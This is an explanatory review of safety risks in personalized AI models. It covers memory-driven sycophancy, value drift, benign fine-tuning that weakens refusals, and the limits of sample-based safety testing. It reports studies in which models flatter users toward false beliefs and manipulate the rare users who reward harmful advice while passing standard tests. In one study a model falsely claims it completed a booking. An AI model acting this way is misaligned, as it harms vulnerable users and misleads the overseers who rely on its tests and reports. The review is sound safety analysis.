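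| Version | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's statements included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the whole conversation | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best and did not reduce recall, even though it was about as short as ordinary stored memories. Sycophancy on moral dilemmas was still about twice as common with the summary as with the full conversation. The summaries also had no way to replace outdated information, so they might contradict each other after many conversations. When the assistant's statements were included, Mem0 often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's own beliefs.

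Retrieving fewer memories can remove most sycophancy, but it can also make models fail on questions that need a memory. When Pulipaka and colleagues retrieved only memories that closely resembled the question, the average failure rate for sycophancy fell from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using a language model to select memories left sycophancy almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues tested five ways of checking or compressing memories after retrieval, and none greatly reduced the problems of excessive personalization without also weakening recall.

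Wang and colleagues asked models to consider whether the profile and memories were necessary before answering. This was very effective at removing irrelevant personal details, but it only partly restored the models' resistance to sycophancy. GPT-5.4 mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 0.4 to 21.0, compared with 99.5 and 55.1 without personalization. A profile can apparently still influence a model's judgement when the model no longer mentions it.

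Another option, which Jain and colleagues suggest for detecting sycophancy, is to generate a second answer without the profile and compare the two. If the answers differ on whether a treatment works, the chatbot could rely on the evidence and use the profile only for tone and length. But if they differ because the profile mentions an allergy, the personalized answer is safer. A developer can use the comparison to find where the profile changed the answer, but someone still has to decide whether the change was appropriate.

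## Value drift and safety testing when each user has a tuned model

Removing a profile from the prompt restores the model that the developer tested. A personal model has different weights from the tested one, and each new round of tuning can move it further away. Value drift can mean this gradual change in the model, which may lose part of its safety training. It can also mean a change in the user, whose views may shift or become more extreme over months of talking to a model that adapts to them. Either kind of drift can happen without the other.

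A model can drift even without training. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, found that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' drift from a user's original instructions during a conversation can level off, and that reminders reduce it. Starting a new conversation also clears the context, whereas changed weights affect every later conversation.

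### The feedback loop, one round at a time

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. The more strongly they believe something, the more likely they are to say it.
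2. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts.
3. It makes a claim about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic one makes whichever claim best supports the user's opinion, even if the claim is false.
4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way, so every claim against vaccines multiplies the user's odds that they are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts at even odds becomes 99% certain that vaccines are dangerous after hearing 12 more claims against them than in their favor. Half of the simulated users reached that point within 100 rounds with a chatbot that was always sycophantic, compared with almost none with an impartial chatbot.

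Forbidding false claims reduced the problem but did not remove it. A chatbot that can choose between two true facts will have at least one against vaccines 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With these settings, a user who is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous will hear more facts against them than for them, even though most facts favor vaccines. Below that level, the user's belief tends to move back toward the truth. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly.

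A personal model adds another step to the loop, because the developer tunes it on the user's ratings. If the user rates agreement highly, the next version will agree more often, and the next round begins with a more confident user and a more agreeable model. This added step is an inference, since Chandra and colleagues kept the rate of sycophancy fixed and their users were ideal reasoners rather than people.

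Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, do let the model learn from its users. In their mathematical model, an AI system and its users repeatedly exchange estimates of an unknown quantity. Each treats the other's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so they count the same evidence many times. They never settle on the truth if

m · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

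where m is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the system trusts each user's estimate, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the system's. A value of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own.

Qiu and colleagues argue that personal models would merely replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their formula suggests that personal models are safer unless tuning greatly increases how much the model trusts its user. A hundred users of a shared model cross the threshold once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, while one user with a personal model crosses it only if the product of the two exceeds 1. Tuning a model on one person's opinions could greatly increase its trust in that person.

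### Evidence from real users

Experiments with people support parts of this loop. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. Most participants who were given a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better.

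There is less evidence that long exposure changes people's views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that argued against their position on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. One reason for the small effect is that the subject never came up for 40% of these participants.

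This result is reassuring about covert persuasion, but the chatbot opposed its users instead of adapting to them. Someone preoccupied with one belief would also bring it up far more often than most people bring up basic income.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization directly by having 992 people talk to a model about their relationships over five days. Depending on the group, the model used a survey about the person, memories of earlier conversations, or neither. People felt closer to the model over time, but at about the same rate in all three groups, so repeated use seemed to matter more than personalization. The study personalized the prompt, not the weights, and five days may be too short for a person's values to change.

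*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* acknowledges that a personalized system could gradually steer users toward preferences that are commercially or politically useful to someone else. It presents this as a risk rather than an experimental finding.

### Ordinary tuning can weaken refusals

Experiments have shown that tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions made models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples was enough to make a model comply with such requests.

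The problem persists in newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tuned eight chat models on harmless data, usually with LoRA and 1,600 examples. They counted how often each tuned model complied with 288 harmful requests. The compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 tuned models. The table shows results for four of the original models, with ranges covering different datasets and training runs.

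| Model | Before tuning | LoRA on general instructions or coding | LoRA on maths or medical questions | Full fine-tuning on general instructions or coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 40.6–70.8% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | Not tested |

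A simple classifier trained on each original model's internal states separated harmful requests from harmless ones just as well in the tuned versions. But at the last point before the answer began, the tuned models' internal states for harmful requests were more like those for harmless ones than they had been before tuning. Tuning apparently left the models able to recognize harm but made them less likely to act on that recognition.

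A small dataset can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. In a set of runs where refusals ended up weaker, the compliance rate rose by 22 points overall and by 9 points within the first 200 examples. Ines has 200 newsletter articles. However, none of the datasets came from a single person, so the effect of personal data has to be inferred. Someone's varied conversations with a chatbot probably resemble the general instructions, while headlines about moss may be closer to the narrow tasks that did little damage.

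Other studies disagree about how large the effect is. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned four smaller models for five passes through each dataset. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common, and the two models with eight billion weights ended with about the same rate as before tuning. Most of the datasets consisted of questions with checkable answers, which fits the pattern in the table. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training the same Llama model on the same kind of maths problems that had done no damage in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, so the training settings evidently matter too.

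Measurement errors also make safety results harder to interpret. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained to answer with one letter or word sometimes did the same in response to harmful requests, and the study's automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A personal adapter that has lost the ability to follow instructions could cause similar false alarms.

For users with unusual speech, the risk depends on whether the model answers spoken questions or only transcribes them, because a model that only transcribes has no refusals that tuning could weaken. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, tuned three audio-language models that answer questions on random samples of harmless spoken questions. On one test, the share of harmful answers from Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 7.7% to between 13.9% and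 24.6%, depending on the size of the sample. Kimi-Audio's share was 4.6% before tuning and ranged from 2.9% to 32.7% afterward.

Tuning can also damage behavior that refusal tests do not cover. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini on 3,000 empathetic conversations. The model's accuracy in judging when to share personal information fell by a relative 20.4%, while its score on a test of harmful tasks changed by at most 2%. Training on maths problems hardly affected its privacy judgement. Adding irrelevant facts about users to the empathetic conversations made this accuracy fall further. That suggests a risk for personal tuning, although the facts were synthetic.

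### Manipulation learned from user feedback

Training a model on user approval can teach it to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to talk to Llama 3 and rate its answers. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process several times.

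In one setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most of them approved of sound advice, but 2% approved of encouragement to give in. The model learned to recognize this 2% from their descriptions of themselves and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because the test questions lacked the details that triggered the behavior. Even a test with realistic users could make the harm look small, because the average would include the 98% of users for whom the model behaves well.

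Safety tests are more likely to miss misbehavior that affects only users with a rare trait. If one user in 10,000 has the trait, a test with 300 randomly chosen users has about a 3% chance of including even one of them. Being unusual does not make someone easy to manipulate, but few test cases resemble outlier users, so an average test will probably not detect a model that treats them differently.

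Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate adapter for each user, but they did not test this. Their reasoning is plausible, because a shared model has to learn which users approve of harmful advice, while a personal model trained on one such user's ratings would get no feedback from anyone else.

The experiment also used no real users, partly because exposing people to such advice would have been unethical. The same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on real evaluators' approval can teach a model to convince them that wrong answers are right. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes broader experiments with people, covering public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The researchers recorded how often models used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed. Running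 experiments like these on every personal model would be impractical.

### What a sample of personal models can show

Suppose that a company has ten million personal models. It tests 300 of them, chosen at random, and all 300 pass. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative. If a share p of all the models were faulty, the probability that the whole sample would pass is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

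This probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With ten million users, about 100,000 models could still be faulty.

With n models in the sample, the bound is roughly 3/n. The company would have to test 30,000 models without a failure to bring the bound down to 1,000 faulty ones. The calculation assumes that the test detects every faulty model. If it detects only half, the bound doubles.

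A sample is most informative about faults with a common cause. If an error in the tuning software affected half of all the models, a random sample of ten would reveal it 99.9% of the time. A sample is less informative about faults concentrated in a small group. Suppose speakers of one language make up 0.5% of users and all 50,000 of them have faulty models. A random sample of 300 models would still have a 22% chance of including none of theirs.

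The 1% bound remains correct for the population as a whole, but one group could suffer all the failures. The company could test 300 models from that group alone if it knew which group to check. This would not help an outlier who belongs to no identifiable group.

The way the company draws its sample matters too. Suppose the 300 models come from 30 batches of ten that were tuned together, and failures within a batch have a correlation of 0.5. The sample is then worth only about

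300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent models, and the bound rises to roughly 5%.

The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that real failures are partly shared across tuned models and partly individual. In their seven main models, LoRA tuning on general instructions or coding weakened refusals in 54 of 63 cases, a pattern that even a small sample would reveal. But repeating the same tuning with a different random seed changed compliance with harmful requests by up to 26 points. So one adapter can pass a safety test that another fails, even if both were trained on the same data.

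### Safeguards for personal models

Testing every adapter avoids the sampling problem but takes a lot of computation. With the 288 requests that Cao and colleagues used, ten million models would have to produce 2.9 billion answers after every update. A model that refused all 288 could still comply with about 1% of similar requests, by the same calculation as before. The researchers' classifier might provide a first check that takes less computation, because the model doesn't have to write anything. The classifier's readings just before the answer closely tracked how much refusals had weakened.

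Williams and colleagues trained models to win users' approval and found that mixing in safety examples did little to reduce harmful behavior, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. The safety examples did improve scores on standard tests, so they could give developers false confidence.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but it could make the manipulation subtler. In a task where the booking system had failed, the model trained on unfiltered data learned to claim that it had made the booking, while the one trained on filtered data learned to talk users out of booking.

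Some methods limit how tuning can change the weights. RefusalGuard preserved refusals much better than standard LoRA after training on maths problems, and the model still solved those problems about as well. Li, Si and colleagues (2025) also report better results than standard LoRA with *SaLoRA*, which adds a fixed safety component to the adapter. Roh and colleagues used a simpler method for audio-language models, reducing harmful answers to almost zero by adding a written safety instruction to the prompt.

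Another safeguard is to tune only the part of the model that needs to change, such as the encoder when the user has dysarthria. In an audio-language model, this would leave the language model's weights as the developer tested them. The evidence that this protects safety is indirect. When Roh and colleagues instead tuned the language model and kept the encoder fixed, refusals weakened. Tuning the encoder could still affect refusals, because it changes the language model's input.

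Tuning a model's style can also change its judgement. Goel and colleagues found that training models on empathetic conversations made them worse at protecting private information.

Readable profiles don't change the model's weights, so the developer has only one model to test, and users can delete entries that are wrong. But profiles can make models more sycophantic, as Jain and colleagues found, and even harmless memories can weaken refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a dangerous request about fire with detailed instructions because the user's memories of hiking made the request seem to be about campfires.

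In tests of five models, memories raised the share of harmful answers from 14.5% to 24.5–29.3% for GPT-4o and from 9.0% to 21.4–30.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, depending on the memory system. For four of the five models, the increase was smallest with Mem0, which stores more abstract notes than most of the other systems. Asking the model to check whether memories had made a harmful request seem legitimate reduced the number of harmful answers. A developer who relies on profiles therefore still has to test the model with many of them.

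Removing a separate adapter restores the weights that passed the original tests. The developer can also start each update from the shared base instead of the previous adapter, so small changes do not accumulate. This does not help if the same harmful ratings remain in the training data, and it cannot reverse a change in the user's own views.

Choosing the training data carefully may also help. *SPRInG* (2026), a method that keeps updating a personal adapter, did consistently worse when trained on all of a user's interactions than when trained on a selection of them. This comparison measured the quality of the answers, not their safety.

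A reset also removes the benefit of tuning, so the German speaker would again have an almost useless recognizer.

### Errors that a shared model spreads to everyone

Keeping everyone on a shared model does not avoid these dangers. The manipulative model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues was shared, and so was the flattering version of GPT-4o. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users is enough to spread false information through a shared model's answers. With personal models, that feedback would mainly affect the people who gave it.

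A shared model can also make its users more alike. Qiu and colleagues analyzed real conversations with GPT models and found that the range of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of some new versions, though it increased in some cases. The drops are consistent with a feedback loop between the model and its users but do not prove one. A shared model can also impose the majority's preferences on everyone else.

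Faults are easier to find and correct in a shared model than in a personal one. Many people encounter the same behavior, outside researchers can test it, and one update can fix it for everyone. A fault in a personal model harms fewer people, but the model's only user may like the faulty answers, and nobody else is likely to see them.
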